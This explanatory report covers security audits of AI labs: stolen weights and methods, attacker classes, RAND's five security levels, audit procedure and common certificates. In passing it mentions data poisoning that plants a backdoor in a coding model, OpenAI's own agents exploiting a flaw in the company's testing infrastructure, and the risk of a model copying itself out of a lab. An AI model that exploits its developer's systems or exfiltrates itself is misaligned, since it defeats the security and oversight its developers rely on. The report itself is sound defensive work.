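# Security audits of AI labs: information security, physical security, incident response and protection against state espionage

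## What AI labs have to protect, and from whom

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. A security audit of a lab is an independent examination of how well the company protects its models, research and systems against theft, tampering and misuse. The auditors compare the lab's protective measures with a stated standard, and they have access that outsiders don't to access logs, network plans and the staff who run the systems. Banks and cloud providers have had such audits for decades. AI labs are unusual because they are young companies that release products quickly while holding technology that the intelligence services of large states want.

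### What there is to steal

Most of the value sits in the model weights, the numbers (billions of them or more) that a model learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without the lab. But a lab holds a good deal else:

- Research methods and code. This covers the training recipes, the software and the architecture, which is the structure of the model before training starts.
- Training data. Much of it comes from the public web or from commercial sellers, so the lab never had exclusive control of it. An attacker may care more about changing it than about reading it.
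- Outputs, meaning the answers customers pay for. A rival can train its own model on them. The same goes for hidden reasoning, the working a model writes out before it answers, which labs mostly keep from customers. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, described a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers from the firm Xint move such reasoning from one model to another, which could make a copycat model cheaper to build.
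- Customer data: conversations, uploaded documents, other companies' source code.
- Cryptographic keys, the short secret strings that unlock encrypted data or let one machine prove its identity to another. They are worth nothing in themselves. A thief takes them to get at everything above.

### Why the weights come first

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, covers only the first of these assets, model weights. Weights are expensive to produce because they require computing power, data and a long series of improvements to the training method. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays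 only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of new models, describes a model's weights as in effect one computer file somewhere in the lab. RAND says this file is terabytes in size for a leading model, so it could fit on a few portable hard drives. RAND counts the size as a help to the defender, because terabytes leaving a network are much easier to spot than a short document. A model's architecture is harder to protect, because an engineer can memorize it and many more employees need to know it than need access to the weights. The weights are the most valuable thing a lab owns and also one of the more defensible, so it is reasonable to start with them.

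Someone who steals a model's weights can also escape the lab's safeguards. When a customer asks a hosted model for help with a weapon, the model may refuse, the lab's monitoring may flag the request, and the lab can close the account. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence with over 100 expert contributors, point out that someone holding the weights can remove the refusals with further training and use the model unmonitored. Once copies are circulating, nobody can recall them or make them useless, as a lab can with a stolen password by issuing a new one.

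However, stolen weights lose value over time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. On that estimate, a thief gains a lead of some months over what is available for free. Those months could matter a great deal to a state that wants a particular hacking ability now. A competitor might do better to steal the research methods, which carry over to later models. RAND acknowledges that code, data and architecture also need protection but leaves them out of scope, as does an auditor who checks only the weights.

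### Three ways security can fail

Security specialists divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read something. It fails when an attacker copies the weights to a machine outside the lab. Copying protected data out of where it should stay is called exfiltration.

Integrity means that data and systems remain as their owner intended. Suppose an intruder slips documents into the training data that teach a coding model to leave a small security hole whenever it works for one bank. This is data poisoning, and the hidden behaviour is a backdoor. The model does well on every ordinary test because none of them mentions the bank, and the lab then ships it to millions of users. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda drawn from interviews with people in industry and government,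 names data poisoning alongside theft as a threat to advanced systems. A June policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) classes both malicious modification and exfiltration of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

Availability means that systems work when people need them. In *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, Woollacott quotes an expert who warned that skilled intruders could plant backdoors in an AI company's systems and later use them to disrupt its operations or shut them down. For a lab, that might mean losing a half-finished training run, or an outage for every customer at once.

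These goals conflict. The surest way to keep a file confidential is an air gap, meaning the system that holds it has no network connection to the outside. A lab cannot air-gap a model it sells online, because customers reach it over the internet at all hours, and RAND notes that this access limits how far the lab can isolate the model. A lab could air-gap a model it uses only for research.

### What counts as secure

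A control is a specific protective measure that an auditor can check. It can be technical, such as an alarm on large outgoing data transfers; physical, such as a locked cage around the servers; or organisational, such as a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights. Some attacks get past well-maintained controls. For example, a lab that installs every software update within an hour is still vulnerable to a zero-day, which is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it.

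No set of controls stops everyone, so "secure" means little without a threat model, which states the attackers, targets and methods a defence should withstand. The essay *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes one from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching protections to the danger of a model. For the level of protection it calls ASL-3, Anthropic committed to defending against hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but it excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

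An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, by choice or under pressure. Anthropic calls insiders "basic" if they have no access to the systems that process weights, and "sophisticated" if they have that access or can request it for a limited time. Its security standard excludes sophisticated insiders. Because the definition depends on access rather than skill, this exclusion covers an engineer who works with the weights every day and has no talent for hacking. An auditor could truthfully report that a lab meets the standard even if that engineer could steal the model. Anyone reading an audit result should therefore check the threat model first.

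### Who the attackers are

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, but it helps to know first what different attackers are after. Attackers now include programs as well as people.

Criminals want money. Customer data, keys and stolen computing time are easier to sell than a model that needs a data centre to run, though a criminal could hold weights to ransom. A small team can carry out a serious break-in. In September 2026, three researchers from a small Indian firm called Hacktron used an Anthropic model to get into OpenAI during security testing, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They reached the company's private code, as International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) recounts. Criminals have access to similar tools. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026)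 describes a method of running largely autonomous attacks that its investigators first documented in a suspected state campaign in November 2025. Less than a year later, they found it in use among every class of attacker they investigated, and they no longer treat sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. This makes it harder to interpret a lab's promise to protect against criminals but not states.

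Competitors want a model's abilities without paying to develop them. They do not need to break in, because they can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. US agencies have accused six Chinese firms of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Insiders act from many motives, including curiosity. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used their access to get into the environment of a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. The worker was able to use the model but did not get a copy of its weights. The case shows that a lab's insiders include people it does not employ.

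States can do all of the above and combine them. An intelligence service can recruit an employee, stockpile zero-days, tamper with hardware on its way to a data centre, and wait years for a result. RAND remarks that discussions of security at commercial companies often leave out high-priority state operations. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and add that the labs lack governments' classified intelligence about threats.

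The newest attackers are AI agents, programs built on a model that carry out long tasks by themselves. Labs run many of them on their own computers with real passwords and permissions, so an agent has much the same access as an insider. In 2026, OpenAI's agents found and exploited a flaw in the company's own testing infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked studying such "self-attacks" fifth among the most cost-effective things the field could do.

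### Audits and other kinds of testing

People often use "AI safety testing" to describe quite different exercises. A test of dangerous abilities measures, for example, whether a model can help someone make a pathogen at all. Red-teaming a chatbot means using trick prompts and role play to try to get that help from it, although the lab has trained it to refuse. A security audit examines the company rather than the model's answers, to determine whether someone could take or alter the model's weights.

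A lab needs to protect its model's weights from theft and the model itself from misuse by customers. In a May 2025 account of its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic describes separate standards for the two and uses thresholds of dangerous capability to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Preventing misuse depends partly on preventing theft. Months of red-teaming may show that a chatbot almost never complies with harmful requests, but that result doesn't apply to a stolen copy once someone has trained it not to refuse.

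The word "red-teaming" causes some of the confusion, because security specialists also use it for mock attacks on an organisation's computers and buildings. Gekker and colleagues list red-teaming of AI systems and their infrastructure separately from auditing, and recommend more work on each. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells both services, and they disclose this conflict of interest. The distinction is still sound, because a mock attack finds some ways in, while an audit covers the controls more broadly, including those the mock attackers didn't try.

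### Has anyone stolen a model?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and that still appears to be true a year later. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved private code, unauthorised use of a model, or copied outputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the Financial Times called the two companies' systems highly vulnerable to state hackers in early December, but this was not a report of a theft.

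RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second. The cases are Meta's language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Meta had shared its weights with approved researchers, and a copy ended up on the open internet. An employee of a Mistral customer with early access leaked the Mistral model. In both cases, people who already had the file passed it on, so nobody had to break into either company.

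The clean record should probably give little comfort, though how much depends on who the thief is.

 

A lab without good logs may never notice that a file has been copied, because the original stays in place. A lab that does notice a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The 2023 theft of product secrets from OpenAI, which Woollacott's article covers, became public only through press reports the following year. A state that had stolen a model would want to use it in secret on its own computers, where no outsider could recognise it.

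Suppose someone starts with a 30 per cent suspicion that a certain kind of attacker has already stolen a leading model's weights. Hacktivists would publish the weights and extortionists would threaten to, so the public might hear of nine in ten such thefts. Hearing of none would then lower the suspicion to about 4 per cent. The public might hear of only one in ten thefts by spies, so hearing of none would lower the suspicion only to about 28 per cent. These inputs are invented, but the gap between the two results remains under any reasonable choice of inputs. The absence of publicly known thefts is therefore decent evidence that no activist or extortionist has taken a leading model, but almost no evidence about whether a state has.

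## The five security levels used to rate a lab

Reviewers can judge a lab by which attackers its defences would stop. Most public judgements of this kind use a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report led by Sella Nevo. The report sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level can probably stop attacks in the class with the same number.

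### The five classes of attacker

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A personal set of hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced specialists | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
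| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies and similar bodies | 100 people skilled in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable of these bodies | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same state powers, plus access built up over decades |

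Insiders are an awkward fit for OC3, which also covers crime syndicates. A disgruntled senior researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but already has access to the systems. RAND groups the two because defending against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap.

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence service can run both OC4 and OC5 operations. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. Calling a lab "safe from China" therefore means little without saying how badly China wants the model.

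States can also do more than their budgets suggest. An OC3 gang and an OC4 agency both have about $100,000 to spend per person, but the agency has more people, legal powers and tools it has already paid for. RAND points out that a state with a stock of hacking tools can reuse them at little extra cost, so the cost of developing an attack from scratch doesn't reliably predict whether a state would use it.

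### What a level means

An SL1 system can likely stop amateurs, an SL2 system most opportunistic attempts by professionals, an SL3 system crime syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system most standard operations by leading state agencies. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations.

These definitions describe outcomes and don't mention specific controls such as firewalls or guards. RAND does give a benchmark for each level, listing the controls that its experts thought would be roughly the minimum for reaching it, but it calls these lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Rating a lab at SL3 means predicting that a crime syndicate would probably fail to steal its weights. The controls are evidence for that prediction, but a lab could have all of them and still fall short of that level.

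Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models, adopts RAND's levels as goals and principles and explicitly leaves out the benchmark lists. This is consistent with RAND's intent, but it gives outsiders less to check, because Google chooses the measures that are supposed to meet each goal.

The scale doesn't specify which level a lab needs. Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams. It recommends a lower level for a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks. Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want such a model, but judges that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. Someone who worries more about states could accept RAND's scale and still disagree with Google's recommendation.

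### How RAND built the scale

The team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were government security specialists, people from the wider security industry, independent AI experts who had worked at leading labs, and two specialists in insider threats.

With the help of experts and a review of the literature, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to a model's weights. They range from guessing passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover of the building. RAND generally included a vector only if it had evidence that someone had used it in a real attack. It made exceptions for new AI-specific methods that most of the experts commenting on them thought likely, and for a few state techniques that several experts vouched for but could not document publicly.

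The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each step covers 20 percentage points. Some of RAND's results were:

| Attack vector | OC3 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 4 (60–80%) | 5 (over 80%) |
| Having access to zero-days in bulk | 2 (20–40%) | 5 (over 80%) |
| Getting an agent hired by the lab | 1 (up to 20%) | 5 (over 80%) |
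| Reaching data on an air-gapped network | 2 (20–40%) | 4 (60–80%) |

"Success" in these numbers means a useful step towards the weights, which may still leave the attacker a long way from copying them. The estimates assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 defences, except that when a vector involves beating a specific defence, the victim has that defence. The last row therefore assumes an air gap, and the experts still thought that a top-priority state operation would probably get across it.

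To turn scores into levels, RAND started from the rule that if a class of attacker scores above 1 on a vector, defences against that vector belong in the level with the same number or a lower one. Getting an agent hired scores 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4, so defences against it start at SL4.

Under this rule, the number of routes a lab has to worry about rises with each level. Amateurs score above 1 on 10 of the 38 vectors, OC2 attackers on 15, OC3 on 29, OC4 on 37 (all but the military takeover) and OC5 on all 38. The biggest jump is from OC2 to OC3, so a lab that moves from SL2 to SL3 has nearly twice as many routes to worry about.

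The rule was only a starting point, and the team settled the final lists through repeated rounds of consultation. It added a requirement for independent security layers, which are lines of defence that still hold when another one fails. SL3 calls for two, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. RAND justifies these layers by arguing that defending against an attacker with two zero-days is a different problem from defending against one with fifty, who can break through one layer after another. States can build up such a stock cheaply. China, for example, legally requires people who find zero-days to report them to the government before telling the software's maker.

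### One file at four levels

Suppose a lab has just finished training a model, and a researcher needs to run experiments on the weights.

At SL2, the file is stored encrypted on company servers and never on a laptop. (Some labs may have fallen short of even this, since the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says researchers' own machines sometimes still hold weights.) The researcher logs in with a physical security key, and the system records the visit in a log that nobody can edit. The whole development team may have the same access. An accredited outside firm has reviewed the system and tried to break in. These measures do little to stop the researcher from stealing the file. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, though it says they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

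At SL3, researchers no longer handle the model weights directly. They send requests through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult, and sensitive steps need approval from more than one person. Far fewer people have access, and security staff monitor what they do. The staff also plant honeypots, which are decoys that no honest employee has a reason to touch.

At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points. A physical device limits how fast data can leave the system, so copying terabytes would take a very long time. Confidential computing, where the hardware supports it, keeps the weights encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator while the model runs. Researchers can't bring phones near the equipment. Work gets noticeably slower, and RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that have this effect.

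At SL5, the weights are on a network with no outside connection, and someone supervises everyone who enters the room. Even a person with full approval can't carry large amounts of data out. There is no backup method for recovering a lost key. Engineers may not plug in an outside device to diagnose a fault, even when customers are waiting.

Copies of the model that serve customers are one large exception to the isolation. RAND said in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to run a public product at SL5 and that more research was needed. It concluded that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

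### Hard cases

A lab with every SL3 control and one badly configured server might still pass if it is judged by the list of controls. The list includes monitoring of configurations, which the lab does, even though it missed this server. If the lab is judged by outcome, the result depends on what the server leads to. If it holds a forgotten copy of the weights, the lab is only as secure as that server. Such mistakes are also useful to nearly every attacker. RAND's experts gave misconfiguration a 2 for both amateurs and OC2 attackers and a 3 for every class above them, so a billion-dollar operation has little advantage over a criminal gang here.

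If an intruder can use the server to get past only the first of SL3's two layers, the second should still stop them and the lab keeps its level. This assumes the layers are independent. If they share an administrator's password, an intruder who steals it could get past both.

On RAND's definitions, a lab with excellent networks and careless hiring can't be above SL2, the highest level that ignores insiders, however much it has spent on its networks. Averaging a 4 for networks and a 1 for staff into a 2 or a 3 makes no sense, because an attacker can choose the weaker route. RAND says that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another, and it already scores bribing staff at 4 for OC3.

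A single number doesn't show which category is limiting a lab's rating, though. A lab kept at SL2 by its hiring practices needs different fixes from one kept there by slow software updates, so a rating would be more informative if it also named the weakest category.

A rating should also name the asset it covers. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale to research methods and know-how, with 44 attack vectors and a parallel set of five levels. They note that a lab might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. The experts they consulted rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. For weights, the 2024 study had given bribery and extortion a score of only 1 for OC1 and OC2. The difference makes sense because a researcher can give away a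 training trick in a casual conversation. Careless hiring therefore probably puts a lab's methods at even greater risk than its models.

**A lab can fall to a lower security level without changing anything if AI makes its attackers more capable.** Except for insiders, RAND defines attackers in OC1 to OC4 mostly by the people, time and money they put into an operation. Suppose AI tools let one specialist with $10,000 do work that used to take ten specialists and $1 million. That attacker still belongs to OC2, but now has abilities that RAND expected from OC3. Defences that used to stop OC2 attackers may no longer do so, in which case the lab no longer meets SL2. OC5 is partly an exception because its definition includes expertise "years ahead" of public knowledge, so it rises as the technology advances.

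The best attempt to measure this effect is fairly rough. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack. They consulted nine security experts about one of the models and used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates at scale. They estimated that the AI available at the time increased the expected harm in seven of the nine, with no consistent pattern in whether weak or strong attackers gained more. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which measure economic damage from cyberattacks in general rather than theft of model weights. The results support the view that security levels decay, but give little evidence of how fast.

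AI also helps defenders, but in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 policy proposal, Nevo argues that attackers can adopt new tools sooner because defenders need evaluations and approvals before they change a critical system. If that is right, security levels decay most just after a jump in AI ability. RAND listed seven of its attack vectors as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and password cracking. Finding zero-days is not among the seven, but it probably would be today. A security level needs at least a date next to it, and a level dated 2024 is of little use now.

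### Criticisms and replies

The most obvious criticism of the scale is that it rests on expert opinion. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation. The scale is therefore least reliable at SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter for state espionage.

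RAND argues that expert judgement is better than measurement here because a count of known attacks would make states look weaker than they are. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public. This is a good reason to ask experts, but it doesn't show that they were right, and readers can't check the few judgements that rest on unpublished cases.

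*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review, observes that RAND defines its attackers with numbers but never says what probability it means by "likely", and suggests attaching one. The definitions also lack a time period, which matters because a state can try repeatedly. Suppose an SL4 lab defeats 90 per cent of OC4 operations. If a state makes ten independent attempts, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so the lab would probably lose the model even though it would probably stop any given attempt. Real attempts aren't independent, since a lab that catches one may fix the flaw it used. Even so, a claim like "nine in ten such operations would fail over the next two years" would be much clearer than "SL4", although it would still be an expert's estimate.

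The levels are also open to interpretation by labs and reviewers, because no official body awards them. When EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that security reviews had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of five, there was no certificate to check. Google has added its own level, "Security Level 2+", which supplements SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, the attackers in OC3. A system that would probably stop them would already be at SL3 by RAND's definition, so "2+" must mean that the lab has taken measures against these attackers but does not claim that the measures would probably work. That may be an honest description of a company's security, but it rates the lab's effort rather than whether attackers would be stopped.

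RAND meant the five levels to give companies and governments a shared vocabulary, not to serve as a certification scheme, because each security team could otherwise decide for itself what "secure" meant. It also worried that a rigid checklist would draw attention away from a lab's particular weaknesses. Others can build stricter standards on top of the levels, as the SL5 Task Force has begun to do for the highest one with its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). A remaining weakness is that two reviewers could give the same lab different levels without either breaking a rule.

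The scale also covers only the theft of weights by people. Google uses it for the risk that a model might copy itself out of the company, but admits that RAND did not design it for that. A model working inside the lab doesn't fit any of the five attacker classes well, because it may combine an insider's access with the skill of a professional team.

The most serious objection to SL5 is that no lab may be able to reach it, because full protection from states may be impossible. This is partly mistaken, since SL5 only requires a lab to stop most top-priority operations. The lower levels would also still be useful if SL5 were impossible. States can mount only a handful of OC5 operations, so a lab that really was at SL4 would force a state to use one of them, and many states would choose a different target.

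A stronger version of the objection is that a thousand people with a billion dollars and several years might usually succeed even against a lab with every SL5 control, especially if the model is in daily use. Nevo concedes that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of the best AI systems and defend them against such an operation. Nevo argues that the United States should develop the tools now so that SL5 is an option if AI becomes important enough to need it, and that most of those tools would help against lesser attackers anyway. That is a decent argument for doing the work, but we won't know whether the result qualifies as SL5 until someone builds such a system and lets a team with a state's abilities attack it.

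## What a security audit examines and how deeply

An audit is the usual way to collect evidence of a lab's security level. It requires a standard, an independent auditor, access to private evidence, and a conclusion that customers, insurers or a government can rely on without redoing the work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the auditor's work into verification and evaluation. Verification means checking a specific claim, such as "only 40 people can read the weights", while evaluation means judging the lab's systems and practices against a standard. An auditor has to do both, because a lab that claims very little will pass verification easily.

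Four other exercises are easy to confuse with an audit:

- In a self-assessment, the company judges itself. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI rated its new model GPT-6 Astra as a critical cybersecurity risk. According to State of AI's *Your AI Vendor Is Issuing Its Own SOC 2* (2026), OpenAI had also written the framework, set the threshold and run the tests. A company has more reason to exaggerate its defences than its product's dangers, so a self-assessment of security deserves even less trust.
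- A vulnerability scan is a program that compares the software on a network with a list of known flaws. The results are useful evidence, but a scan won't find a password that six people share, or a zero-day.
- A certification is a certifying body's decision, after an audit, that a company meets a standard. It reduces all the evidence to a yes, so readers usually don't learn what the auditor found along the way.
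- A government inspection rests on legal powers. An inspector can demand entry and punish a refusal, while an auditor works under a contract and can only report one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count an unjustified refusal against the lab, as financial auditors already do.

### How an audit proceeds

The auditor and the lab first agree on which assets, systems, sites and dates the audit will cover. Mistakes in this scope are hard to repair later. A lab has many copies of its models, including unfinished versions, research variants, previews for partners and sometimes weights on a customer's own servers. An auditor who examines only the public product might correctly find it well protected while the storage for research models is unprotected. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a sound conclusion about one part that misleads people about the whole. They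 want auditors to be free to widen the scope after the audit has started.

The auditor next considers the threat model, meaning the attackers the lab claims it can stop. An auditor can ignore the possibility that someone tampered with the servers on their way to the data centre if the lab claims only to stop criminal gangs, but must consider it if the lab claims SL4.

Then the auditor asks for documents. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort an auditor's evidence into four types:

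- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes
- procedural, such as system documentation
- operational, such as interviews and incident records
- technical, such as logs, settings and the systems themselves

Charts and documentation let an auditor judge whether a control is well designed. To find out whether it works, the auditor also needs interviews, incident records and logs. In 2017, attackers exploited known flaws that staff at the American credit agency Equifax had left unpatched. Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, so an auditor who read only the documents could have concluded that its security was good.

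In interviews, a good auditor asks engineers to carry out a task rather than describe it, and asks people in different teams the same questions. To inspect a system, the auditor watches an engineer pull its list of accounts live, because a spreadsheet from last week may be out of date or edited to look better. If a control operates hundreds of times a year, the auditor checks a sample of those occasions. The auditor may also test controls by trying to get around them. The broadest such test is a penetration test, an authorised attack on the lab's systems.

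The auditor writes up each problem as a finding. In an example from Gomez and colleagues, the lab's routine deletion schedule had wiped data about an incident before anyone investigated it. The auditor rates this a medium risk, explains that the lab can't work out what caused the incident, and recommends keeping flagged sessions longer, perhaps 90 days. Management agrees to a fix, with a named owner and a deadline.

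The lab can correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor should record any objections that remain. After the lab makes its repairs, the auditor checks them again, because a closed ticket only means that someone considered the job done. The final report gives the scope, any exclusions, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. The lab's board gets the full text, and the public usually gets a summary.

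Even a careful report goes out of date, because someone can change a setting the day after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion to lapse automatically if any of them changes. They suggest a deep review of slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, extra reviews after major events such as a release or an incident, and automatic monitoring of anything that changes daily.

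### One control, checked four ways

Suppose a lab has this control: people who leave lose access to the model weights within an hour.

The auditor can start by reading the policy, which is quick and may be enough to find a flaw. For example, the policy may cover employees but not contractors, or may not assign anyone to tell the IT team when someone leaves. A good policy shows only that the control would work if everyone followed it.

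Next, the auditor can read the settings. In a well-run lab, someone's account closes automatically when the personnel system records their departure. The auditor might find that this works for the main login, but that the research computers have their own list of keys, which an engineer updates by hand. Settings are much better evidence than a policy, but they show only how things stand today, so they can't rule out an earlier fault that has since been fixed.

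To learn about the past, the auditor takes a random sample of 25 people who left in the last year and compares the time each person left with the time the lab cut off their access. Suppose all 25 lost access on time. That sounds reassuring, but it allows a surprisingly high rate of failure. If a share *p* of all leavers kept their access, the chance of drawing 25 in a row who didn't is

(1 − *p*)^25

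Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 0.11. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 11%. If 200 people left that year, around 20 of them might still be able to reach the weights. To lower that limit to 1%, the auditor would need to check 299 leavers, more than many labs have in a year, and find no failures.

A sample can easily miss a rare fault. If one in a hundred former employees still has access, a sample of 25 has only a 22% chance of including one of them.

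Sampling works well for things like invoices, where a few errors in a thousand do little harm, but poorly for controls where one failure can let someone steal the model. An auditor checking whether former employees still have access should therefore check all of them, which a short program can do by comparing the list of departures with the list of accounts.

That comparison is reliable only if both lists are complete and accurate. Contractors may not be on the payroll, and the person who got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model worked for a contractor. So the auditor should also start from every account that can read the weights and check who owns it and whether that person still works there.

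Finally, the auditor can run a live trial. With the lab's permission, the auditor sets up a fictitious employee with access to the weights (or to a harmless stand-in), has the personnel department process a resignation, and then tries to get back in. The auditor tries the login, a session left open on another computer, and any access tokens, which are strings that let a program in without a password. Closing an account doesn't always cancel these. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, call this problem access persistence and consider it and stolen credentials the two risks that make all the others worse.

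A live trial can expose a fault that doesn't appear in any record, but it covers only one route on one day. It works best if the staff who process resignations don't know about it.

A lab could pass all four checks and still lose its model weights, because none of the controls they cover would stop an engineer from copying the weights the week before resigning. Preventing that takes different controls, which the auditor has to check separately.

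### What the common certificates establish

AI labs already go through conventional audits, and Gomez and colleagues note that they typically list the results on their websites. The usual two are SOC 2, an American type of audit report, and ISO 27001, an international standard. Companies that sell cloud services to the US government also face assessments based on SP 800-53, a government catalogue of over a thousand security and privacy controls, counting variants.

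| Audit | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | On a given date, the company had suitably designed controls for the system it described | Whether the controls worked before or after that date |
| SOC 2 Type II | The controls also worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, apart from any exceptions listed | Systems outside the description, and faults the samples missed |
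| ISO 27001 | The company has a working process for finding risks, choosing controls and reviewing them | Whether the risks it chose to accept are acceptable to anyone else |
| SP 800-53 assessment | Assessors examined records, interviewed staff and ran tests to see whether each selected control was in place and working | Whether the selected controls are enough against a particular attacker |

In the leaver example, a Type I report would use evidence like the policy and the settings, and a Type II report would add the sample of 25.

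All of these audits are more independent than a lab's own account of its security, because outsiders write the rules, other outsiders apply them, and someone vouches for the assessors. For SOC 2, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the criteria, a licensed accounting firm does the audit, and other accountants review that firm. State of AI finds the same arrangement in ISO 27001 and in FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services.

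But a lab worried about foreign states needs to know which attackers it could stop, and none of these audits is designed to show this. With SOC 2 and ISO 27001, the company has a large say in which systems the audit covers and which controls it uses. The standard sets of SP 800-53 controls depend on how much harm a breach would do, not on who might attempt one. A lab could therefore hold every certificate in the table without having considered that an intelligence service might bribe its staff.

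Brundage and colleagues find that conventional security audits are mature and widely used, while outside checks on the protection of model weights are far less developed. A lab that couldn't get a SOC 2 Type II report, the product of one such conventional audit, would be unprepared to defend itself against a state, but a lab that has the report may be unprepared too.

### NIST's overlays for AI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that maintains SP 800-53, is adapting the catalogue to AI with overlays. An overlay is a set of controls selected for one kind of system, with some controls changed or added and specific values filled in.

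The chosen values affect how strict a control is. SP 800-53 requires an organisation to disable departing staff's access within a certain period, but the organisation chooses the period. A lab could choose one hour or thirty days and comply either way. An overlay could fix the period at one hour for anyone with access to model weights.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes overlays for five situations. Four are for organisations that use chat assistants, predictive models, single AI agents or groups of agents. The fifth is for AI developers, so it is the one relevant to labs. In that overlay, NIST intends to link the controls in SP 800-53 to its existing guidance on building generative models securely and on managing their misuse.

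Progress has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline instead, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which covered predictive AI rather than AI developers. In October 2026 NIST renamed the project because an executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST still listed no initial public draft of any overlay at that point.

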